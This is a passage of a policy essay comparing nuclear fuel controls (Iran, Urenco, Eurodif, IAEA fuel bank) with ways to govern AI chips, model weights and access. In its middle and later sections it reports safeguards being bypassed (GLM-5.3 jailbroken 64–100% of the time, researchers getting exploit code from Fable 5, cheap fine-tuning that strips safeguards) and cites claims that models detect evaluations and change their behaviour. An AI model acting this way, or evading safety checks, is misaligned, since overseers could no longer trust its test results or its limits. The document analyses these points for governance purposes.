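The United States made a similar proposal in the 2025 talks. Countries in the region would form a consortium to produce nuclear power, and the enrichment would be done outside Iran. The talks failed, and in June Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Early in 2026 two Iranian officials told The New York Times that Iran still preferred the American proposal to suspending or closing its nuclear programme, as Dnevni avaz's *Teheran se sprema na novi nuklearni dogovor sa SAD* reported. This was surprising because Iran had publicly refused to stop enriching altogether.

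Later that winter, Iranian officials described a different plan. Iran would suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join a regional consortium, while keeping enrichment to 1.5% for medical research. It would also dilute its highly enriched uranium in stages. The Americans wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites and hand over the uranium, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, before the Americans and Iranians had reached an agreement.

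An interim peace agreement in June quickly collapsed, according to Geo News' *Qatar presents Iran with new draft deal to end ME war* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* reported that in early November Iran was studying new proposals on its nuclear programme, but that officials did not disclose their contents. Weiss's *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (2026) cites a later report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67% inside Iran.

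If that offer was real, it did not last. Later in November, Al Arabiya reported that the talks had stalled because the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, still thought a fair formula on enrichment was possible but refused to send Iran's 60%-enriched uranium abroad, according to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Nobody had agreed to set up a consortium, and none of the known proposals from that autumn included one.

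The plant's location would heavily affect what a consortium could achieve. A plant outside Iran would leave Iran as dependent on its partners as it had been on France. A plant inside Iran would give it more security, but the government could expel the partners and keep the machines. The partners could supply sealed centrifuges to protect the design, but Iran could still use them to enrich uranium further. Secrecy would also achieve less than it did at Eurodif, because Iran already knows how to build centrifuges.

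### Sharing the technology or withholding it

Urenco's partners could build centrifuges themselves, which gave them more security than Eurodif's investors had. If a political dispute had broken up either company, each of Urenco's partners would still have had the knowledge to continue enriching uranium, but Eurodif's foreign partners would have had to find another supplier.

That security meant spreading the technology to more people and companies, any of whom might leak it. A country that loses its supplier can sign another contract or wait for relations to improve, but nobody can take back centrifuge designs once another country has learned to use them. This is a strong reason to withhold the technology, particularly when a partner can buy fuel elsewhere. It is less persuasive to a government that expects all its suppliers to refuse at once.

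Urenco's later partnerships reduced this problem but did not solve it for everyone. Areva, the French company that ran Eurodif, acquired half of Enrichment Technology Company, which develops and manufactures Urenco's centrifuges. A treaty signed at Cardiff in July 2005 set the terms, and the text published by the UK government records Areva's intention to use the process for purposes other than weapons. According to Urenco, this treaty and an earlier one signed in Washington extended the Almelo conditions to France and the United States. Both countries already had nuclear weapons, so neither needed Urenco's centrifuges to acquire them. Russia offered Armenia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which have no nuclear weapons, shares at Angarsk without the technology.

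## What in AI could be owned, counted or confined like fissile material?

Pakistan still had to build centrifuges and find uranium to feed them after Khan copied the designs. A copied AI model is easier to misuse. Developers train a model by running a program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips. Governments could count and confine the chips almost as they do fissile material. Once the weights exist, they are more dangerous than the chips, but no accounting system can show how many copies there are.

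### The comparison with uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of the nuclear comparison. Mining and enrichment turn ore into reactor fuel or weapons material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model that may be dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, with peaceful and harmful uses. Governments might therefore use serial numbers, inspections and satellite images to track chips from the factory to the data centre, as they track uranium.

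Chips are an inexact match for fissile material, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledged. Chips process data during training as centrifuges process uranium, so a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. Euratom owns enriched uranium but no enrichment plants, so an authority that owned the world's advanced chips would be closer to the American plan of 1946 than to Euratom.

They also pointed out that chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive. Their most serious reservation was that published model weights would let someone with moderate skill skip training, the step that needs the most chips. Information about bomb design, by contrast, has often not been enough to build a bomb.

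*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such comparisons made by August 2025. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect and changes quickly, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments disagree about AI's risks more than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that any particular nuclear institution would work for AI.

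### Five properties

Nuclear controls rely on five properties of enriched uranium and plutonium. The materials are scarce, because few plants can make them. Inspectors can measure them, within a margin of error. Reactors consume their fuel, so operators have to keep buying more. The materials can't be copied, so any theft reduces the owner's stock. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without at least one of them.

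| | Scarce | Measurable | Consumed in use | Impossible to copy | Needed for the dangerous product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Yes | Yes, within a margin of error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | For training the strongest models |
| Large training runs | Yes | Roughly | Chip time is, the result is not | No, others can copy the result | Less each year |
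| Model weights | Only while secret | The file is, the number of copies is not | No | No | Yes, but another model may do |
| Dangerous capabilities | Only at first | Partly | No | No | They are the hazard itself |

### Chips and training runs

Advanced chips are scarce because only one company can do some of the steps in making them. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues report that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. Chips are also easy to count. A large training run needs thousands of them in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. A country that cannot buy advanced chips has to develop its own chip industry, which takes years.

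Unlike fuel, chips are not used up. A reactor operator whose supplier refuses to sell will eventually have to shut down, but a data centre can keep running for years on the chips it has. A ban on sales therefore works slowly, mainly by denying the buyer newer, faster chips.

A developer can also use chips without possessing them, much as a utility can send its uranium to someone else's enrichment plant. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese companies rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the American government tightened its rules. The Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly postponed new models as a result, while another, DeepSeek, has been moving to Huawei chips. A register of chips would therefore have to record who uses them as well as where they are.

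Chips are necessary for training the strongest models, but running a finished model takes much less computing power. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some small, specialised models could be dangerous and would need few chips even for training.

The size of a training run can be estimated from the number of arithmetic operations:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

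Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed, the run takes about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is close to the research group Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025. Half as many chips could do the same work in 180 days. An inspector who only counted chips therefore could not tell how large a run they had performed, and would need records of their use, which developers may regard as trade secrets.

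This measure resembles the SWU but is a less stable guide to danger. A better centrifuge does not change how many SWU a bomb requires, whereas better AI methods keep reducing the operations needed for a given ability. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and gives the model 126 points on an index that combines many tests. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about a fifth as many operations and scores 146. A rule that covered only training runs at least as large as GPT-4's would therefore not have covered DeepSeek-V3.2, a much more capable model.

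Part of that saving may have come from other companies' training runs. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers have made much of their progress this way, though several of them deny it. If that belief is correct, a large run can contribute to a rival's model even if nobody steals the weights.

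### Weights and dangerous capabilities

Weights are the closest equivalent to plutonium in that whoever holds them has the dangerous product or something near it. In other respects they are more like Khan's centrifuge drawings. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take up 2.4 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Knowing the file's exact size doesn't help anyone count the copies. Running a model does not use up its weights, so a thief needs to steal them only once. An attacker may not need any particular file either, if another model can do the same work.

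Nobody can store or own a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help design a pathogen, because it is not an object. Several developers can also arrive at the same capability independently. It is hard to separate from useful abilities, since finding a flaw in software is the first step in both attacking and repairing it.

Cyber and biological capabilities differ in how much else an attacker needs. A model that can break into networks needs only a computer and a connection. Someone who wants a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so governments can control those too. But the Biological Weapons Convention shows how weak a ban can be when nobody verifies it. The convention has no formal inspection process, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in spite of it until defectors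 exposed the programme.

### Common title to one model

Suppose a group of governments sets up a common body and gives it title to one powerful model. If they followed Euratom exactly, the developer would keep the weights and an unlimited right to use them, so the common body's title would change very little. Under a stricter version, the common body would keep the weights in its own data centre, and licensed users would send requests over a network and receive answers but never the weights. A log of every request and answer would take the place of the material balance.

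Governments would first have to make model weights something that a body can own. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers them, according to a Japanese trade report, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, so developers who object to distillation cite their terms of service rather than copyright.

Once established, the common body would have more day-to-day control than Euratom has, because utilities hold Euratom's fuel. The body could refuse the next request from a user who broke the rules, and it would have a log of what that user had asked for.

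The accounts would not reveal a theft of the weights. Suppose that the body starts the year with three authorised copies, makes two more and deletes one, so it should have four. If an employee copies the file onto a portable drive in June, a count in December still finds four, even with no measurement error, because the original is still there. At a nuclear plant the same formula would show a loss, at least if the loss were larger than the measurement error. The log wouldn't reveal the theft either, because the thief would run the stolen copy on other computers.

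The body would have to watch the exits instead, as nuclear inspectors do with seals and cameras. A limit on outgoing data could help. If 10,000 users each receive 500 bytes of text a second, the data centre sends out 5 megabytes a second, and a thief who took over the whole connection would need five and a half days to remove 2.4 terabytes. A thief who tried to hide the theft by using only 1% of the traffic would need about 18 months, and the model might be out of date by then. But a data limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a hard drive, so the body would also need guards and searches.

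### Why a test cannot prove absence

The common body would also have to decide which models were dangerous enough for it to own. The Euratom Treaty defines special fissile material by its isotopes, which a laboratory can measure. A developer or an inspector can judge a model's capabilities only by giving it tasks, and a model that fails a task might still succeed in other attempts.

Suppose a model can carry out a certain attack in 1% of attempts. If evaluators try 50 times and the attempts are independent, there is a 61% chance they will see no success. An attacker who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one. Attackers can also use instructions or software tools that the evaluators did not think of.

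Test results can also overstate a model's skill. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu, on 13 simulated attacks. It completed three at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in public software and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the test partly measured memory rather than skill at finding flaws.

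A more basic problem is that some models behave differently during tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust to it, and that full access to the weights and training records does not solve this. Uranium's enrichment does not change when an inspector measures it. An AI inspectorate could therefore have the same access rights as Euratom's inspectors and still not know what a model can do.

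### How long restricted release works

Private companies already let others use a model without possessing it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic kept the weights and gave access only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers in September, according to Axios.

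In both cases the company has title and possession, and its customers have only a right of use that it can withdraw. No treaty promises equal access, and no common body reviews the company's choice of customers. Closed models' safeguards can also block legitimate requests. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff asked closed models for help, but the safeguards blocked their requests. The staff used one of Zhipu's GLM models for the defence instead, @IT reports.

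These restrictions don't bind the owner. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical weaknesses in two encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that the company had shared the findings with outside cryptographers and the American government, and that the findings could not be turned into a practical attack. If they could have been, Anthropic alone would have decided whom to tell first.

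Restricted release also works only until someone publishes a model of similar ability. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in emphasising the danger of open models, but Irregular also called GLM-5.3's result the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model.

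Several measurements suggest that such a lead usually lasts for months:

- In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months.
- The lag was longer for cyber capabilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.
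- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long after a closed model each open one reached the same score. The lag was 64 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, released in December.

Raschka compares only public models. Developers may have stronger ones they have not released, so a capability can exist for longer before it becomes generally available than these figures show. The lag may also grow, since Tom's Hardware expects that restrictions on chips and distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

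International institutions work much more slowly than AI develops. The Euratom negotiations took about two years, and the IAEA's fuel bank received its first uranium thirteen years after NTI offered to pay for it. If governments took two years to agree on common ownership of a particular model, anyone might be able to download a better one before they signed. They would need a standing rule that covered each new model from the day its training ended. At the current pace of AI development, even that rule would delay the spread of a capability by only several months unless it also stopped other developers from publishing their models' weights.

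A delay can still help if defenders use it to repair software, as Anthropic's partners did. A ban on publishing weights would last longer but face strong opposition. In July 2026, less than a week after the release of an earlier Kimi model, the White House suggested it might forbid American companies to use Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, according to @IT.

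### What a military exemption would leave out

An exemption like Euratom's for defence material would leave much more uncontrolled in AI than it does in the nuclear industry. If France moves plutonium from a civil store to a weapons plant, the civil accounts record that it has left, and France can no longer put that plutonium to civil use. With an AI model, a government could give its armed forces a copy and keep the civil copy running under the common body's rules. Nothing would be missing from the civil accounts, and nobody outside would see what the armed forces used their copy for.

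The exemption would cover some of the most dangerous uses. Military and intelligence agencies routinely break into foreign networks, so it would apply to the cyber capabilities that companies now restrict. A government could also train new models in military data centres without reporting their size or testing them. If someone stole or published the weights of one of these models, civilians would have a model that the common body had never examined.

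A narrower exemption would require inspectors to tell military systems from civil ones. Hatz cites a 2024 study by Hickey, which drew on a treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles. It concluded that verification depends on making permitted and forbidden AI systems technically distinguishable, which is difficult when both can run the same weights. AI also has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids every Euratom member except France to use the exemption for bombs. Any member of an AI regime could therefore use such an exemption for its strongest models.

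Chips are the easiest part of AI to control. If a government moved 20,000 registered chips to a military site, the civil count would fall by that number, and other governments could use the drop to estimate how large a model might be trained there.

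## Would guaranteed access persuade states not to build dangerous AI themselves?

Governments could apply the fuel banks' bargain to AI. A state would accept limits on developing the most dangerous systems in return for dependable access to AI for safe uses, such as medical research or repairing software. The offer would probably appeal most to countries that could not afford to build such systems anyway, and least to the United States and China, which are already building them. Access would also have to be more reliable than it was in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models three days after their release.

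### What a state would get in return

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries found to comply with the agency's safeguards. To comply, a country would have to regulate its largest training runs and keep track of its chips. The agreement needs only a few active members, because the companies that dominate chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

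Belfield argues that withholding chips would work. Chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within months or years. He also discusses chips that slow down or stop without a regularly renewed digital certificate, which would let suppliers disable chips that a country had already bought.

Unlike a fuel bank, the agreement gives compliant countries the means to train powerful models themselves, which is like supplying an enrichment plant rather than fuel. It therefore regulates how countries develop powerful AI but doesn't require them to give up developing it.

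Belfield's other proposal is closer to shared enrichment. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. It would start with a pilot project and later take over the remaining runs. Access to chips would again be a main reason to join. If the sites were in the United States, the partners would depend on the US government much as Eurodif's foreign investors depended on France.

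Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) consider a wider range of offers in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. Countries with leading AI companies could, for example, share computing power, access to finished models, or some of the profits, and could require recipients to follow safety rules in return. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could also use the same offer to force unrelated concessions from a weaker one.

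| What a country receives | Supplier | Likely condition | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chip-producing countries | Compliance with the agency's safeguards | Exporting governments |
| A place in the allied project | The United States, its allies and companies | Joining a US-led project | Probably the United States |
| Use of a model over a network | The developer | The developer's terms and its government's export rules | The developer or its government |
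| A downloadable model | The developer | A licence, which is hard to enforce | Nobody, once the country has a copy |
| A share of profits or tax revenue | Companies or governments | Whatever the parties negotiate | Whoever pays |

A downloadable model gives a country the most secure supply because nobody can take it back. For the same reason, the supplier could not enforce limits on how the country used it.

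### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a few organisations that defend computer systems.

On the evening of 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

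Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic said that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

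On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at about 100. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of about nineteen days. When Anthropic announced this, it was still working with the government to give its international partners access to Mythos 5.

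The legal process was hard for outsiders to follow. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick asking for the legal basis, the evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Members of Congress, 2026), they said they understood that the department had relied on a rule about military intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

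Allied governments objected to being treated as a risk. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote on 15 June that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also raised sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

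The suspension was short, and customers could fall back on slightly weaker models, but it shows how AI supply differs from fuel supply. A utility with a spare reload would hardly notice a delivery that came nineteen days late, whereas Fable 5's users lost the service that evening. They lost it because of a dispute between the US government and an American company, even though their own governments had no quarrel with Washington.

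### The fuel bank's rules applied to AI

Suppose governments had already set up a reserve of AI access, with release rules copied from the IAEA's LEU Bank. A European country uses Fable 5 to find and fix flaws in its hospitals' software, and applies to the reserve on the night of 12 June.

The country would first have to show that exceptional circumstances had interrupted its supply and that it could not get the service elsewhere. The American order would probably count as exceptional, but the country could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Whether these were adequate substitutes would depend on the task. The reserve would therefore have to define its service by what a model can do, such as finding a certain share of known flaws in a test program. If it named a particular model instead, countries would be entitled to help whenever that model became unavailable, even if others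 could do the same work.

A harder problem arises if a government suspends a model because its safeguards have failed, since a copy in the reserve has the same fault. Uranium in a fuel bank is still safe to use when a supplier refuses to sell for political reasons. The reserve's rules would have to exclude genuine safety recalls, but a supplier could then describe any political cut-off as one. Developing countries raised a similar objection to the fuel banks. The reserve would need its own engineers to test a supplier's claim, which could take longer than the nineteen days the suspension lasted.

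The compliance condition would have to be stricter than the fuel bank's, which lets buyers keep their right to enrich. A country using the AI reserve would first have to promise to stay below some limit, such as not training any model with more than an agreed number of operations without the agency's consent. Inspectors would have to confirm every year, from records of chips and their use, that the country had kept its promise. If the agency excluded any country whose compliance was in question, as the IAEA does, it would turn away the governments most likely to want a rival system.

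An AI agency's director could decide alone on requests, as the IAEA's does, but would have to do so within hours. In June, Lutnick imposed the restriction, chose the exceptions and lifted it. He also said that approving Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). A neutral director would not have that aim, but might lack the power to act. The American controls covered re-export of the models between foreign countries, so moving a copy to a neutral host would not have exempted it. The United States would therefore have to license releases from the reserve in advance and promise not to withdraw the licence.

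The price would have to cover idle capacity as well as use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the country's essential services need 2,000 chips running continuously at $3 per chip per hour. Nineteen days of service would cost 2,000 × $3 × 24 × 19, or about $2.7 million. Keeping those chips idle for a year in case of an interruption would cost about $53 million, because nobody can store an unused hour of computing. The fuel bank can also be small because only one or two countries are likely to need it at a time, but the June order affected every country at once. If twenty such countries relied on the reserve, it would need 40,000 chips at about $1.05 billion a year. The operator could recover much of that cost by renting the chips to customers who agreed to give them up in an emergency.

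The LEU Bank lets buyers use its uranium only as fuel for a power reactor. The AI equivalent would limit the country to agreed services and forbid it to train another model on the answers, remove the safeguards or let another government use its account. The agency could enforce these limits by reading the country's requests, but the requests would describe weaknesses in its hospital computers, which few governments would want to show to a foreign host.

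Replenishment is the only rule that becomes easier for AI, and only in part. The IAEA has to buy new uranium after a sale, while a data centre's capacity is available again as soon as a user leaves. But the model and chips become outdated even if nobody uses them, so the reserve would need every major new model from its suppliers, including those they considered too dangerous to release widely.

### Computing time, stored weights or several suppliers

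A reserve of computing time would consist of chips in a data centre, which a country could use if its normal provider cut it off. The country would also need a model to run on them. An open-weight model would be the simplest choice, since no government could stop the country from using a copy it already had. But whoever ran the data centre could watch what the country did, change the model's answers or turn off the power. Secure hardware can hide some data from the operator, but Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that most such hardware relies on ordinary processors with limited capacity, and cites tests in which AI chips were on average twelve times faster. A country could avoid a foreign host by keeping the chips at home, if it could buy enough of them and they did not depend on a supplier's certificates.

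Holding weights in escrow means that a trusted body keeps a copy of a closed model and releases it when the agreed conditions are met. This would protect a country if the developer went bankrupt or refused service. It would break down in three other ways:

- The copy would soon be out of date. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so an escrowed model that nobody replaced would soon be little better than a free download.
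- Its safeguards would also age. A copy of Fable 5 deposited on 9 June would have lacked the filter that Anthropic trained during the suspension.
- The agency could not undo a release. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by training it on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20.

The escrow body could avoid releasing the weights by running the model itself. It would then need the same computing reserve, and its users would again have to trust the host. Every escrow site would also give thieves another place to steal the weights.

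Contracting with several suppliers is the cheapest arrangement, and the United Arab Emirates chose it for reactor fuel. Contracts with several AI companies would protect a country if one company failed or raised its prices, but would offer much less protection if all the companies answered to the same government. Around the time of the Anthropic order, the American government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A European customer with contracts for both companies' newest models could therefore have lost access to both. Adding a Chinese supplier would reduce that danger, but the Chinese government could restrict access to that supplier's models.

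For ordinary services, the most practical reserve is probably an open-weight model running on a country's own chips. It needs no international agency, and being a few months behind the newest models hardly matters for translation or office work. A guarantee would therefore add little except access to the newest capabilities. Dennis and colleagues list as a weakness of benefit sharing that the market may spread the benefits anyway. Suppliers are least willing to guarantee the capabilities that the market does not spread quickly, such as Mythos 5's skill at attacking software.

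### Why a state might still build its own

Governments want AI for military and economic advantage as well as for its services. A state that hopes to break into its rivals' networks will not be satisfied with a service that forbids this and records its requests. Similarly, reliable fuel for one reactor did not satisfy Iran's other motives for enriching uranium. A promise of access would mean almost nothing to the United States and China, which supply the leading models. They would need to limit each other's development directly, through something closer to an arms control treaty.

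Most other countries may lack the resources to build the most advanced AI. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a leading training run could require tens of millions of chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses, and hundreds of billions of dollars. If so, few countries could compete, and promises from the rest to hold back would add little safety. The bargain would matter most for countries between these extremes. Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also pursuing the most advanced AI. Such countries would probably ask for more than an emergency reserve. The Emirates gave up enrichment in return for a wide programme of nuclear cooperation, and the nearest equivalent in AI would be an offer of data centres, chips and a share of profits. Sharing profits would partly satisfy the economic motive for building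 advanced AI, but not the military one.

Dependence also gives the supplier leverage. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers drew opposite conclusions from the June suspension. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build its own models because the United States could shut its models off at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match Mythos or Fable 5, so he would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. Röttger's approach is quicker and cheaper, and the Netherlands' role in chipmaking gives Europe something to bargain with. A small country that supplies nothing the United States needs would have no comparable threat, so it would benefit from negotiating as part of a bloc, as Euratom's members did over American fuel.

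Restricting access may encourage rival development. Gomes argues that when governments close the main routes to advanced AI without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored models. He cites an American investigation of a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites DeepSeek's R1, a strong open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite export controls on chips.

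This evidence shows that people evade restrictions and that controls did not stop DeepSeek, but not that the controls made China develop AI. China had its own reasons to do that. The reaction to the June suspension is more direct evidence of such an effect, because officials in Brussels and London cited the suspension when they spoke of technological sovereignty. But officials can make such statements without acting on them, and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, another researcher quoted by The Decoder, said that Europe lacked the large data centres and power generation it would need to build its own models.

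Gomes's argument supports a guarantee of access more than it opposes one. He expects a larger share of users to stay within supervised systems if governments restrict dangerous uses but subsidise access to monitored data centres. Some would still leave, especially those who want to avoid supervision. The guarantee would also have to hold even if the supplier's government changed its policy, or it would create the dependence he warns about.

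He would prefer to let model weights circulate and build the controls into the chips that run them. The chips would keep tamper-resistant records of large training runs, regularly report that they were following the rules, and lose some capabilities if they failed to report. Regional bodies such as the African Union could do the checks, so that rich countries would not control them alone. Chips made before the rules took effect would keep running for years without these controls. Whoever issued permits for the newer chips could also cut a country off, so sharing that power among several governments would matter as much as the technology.
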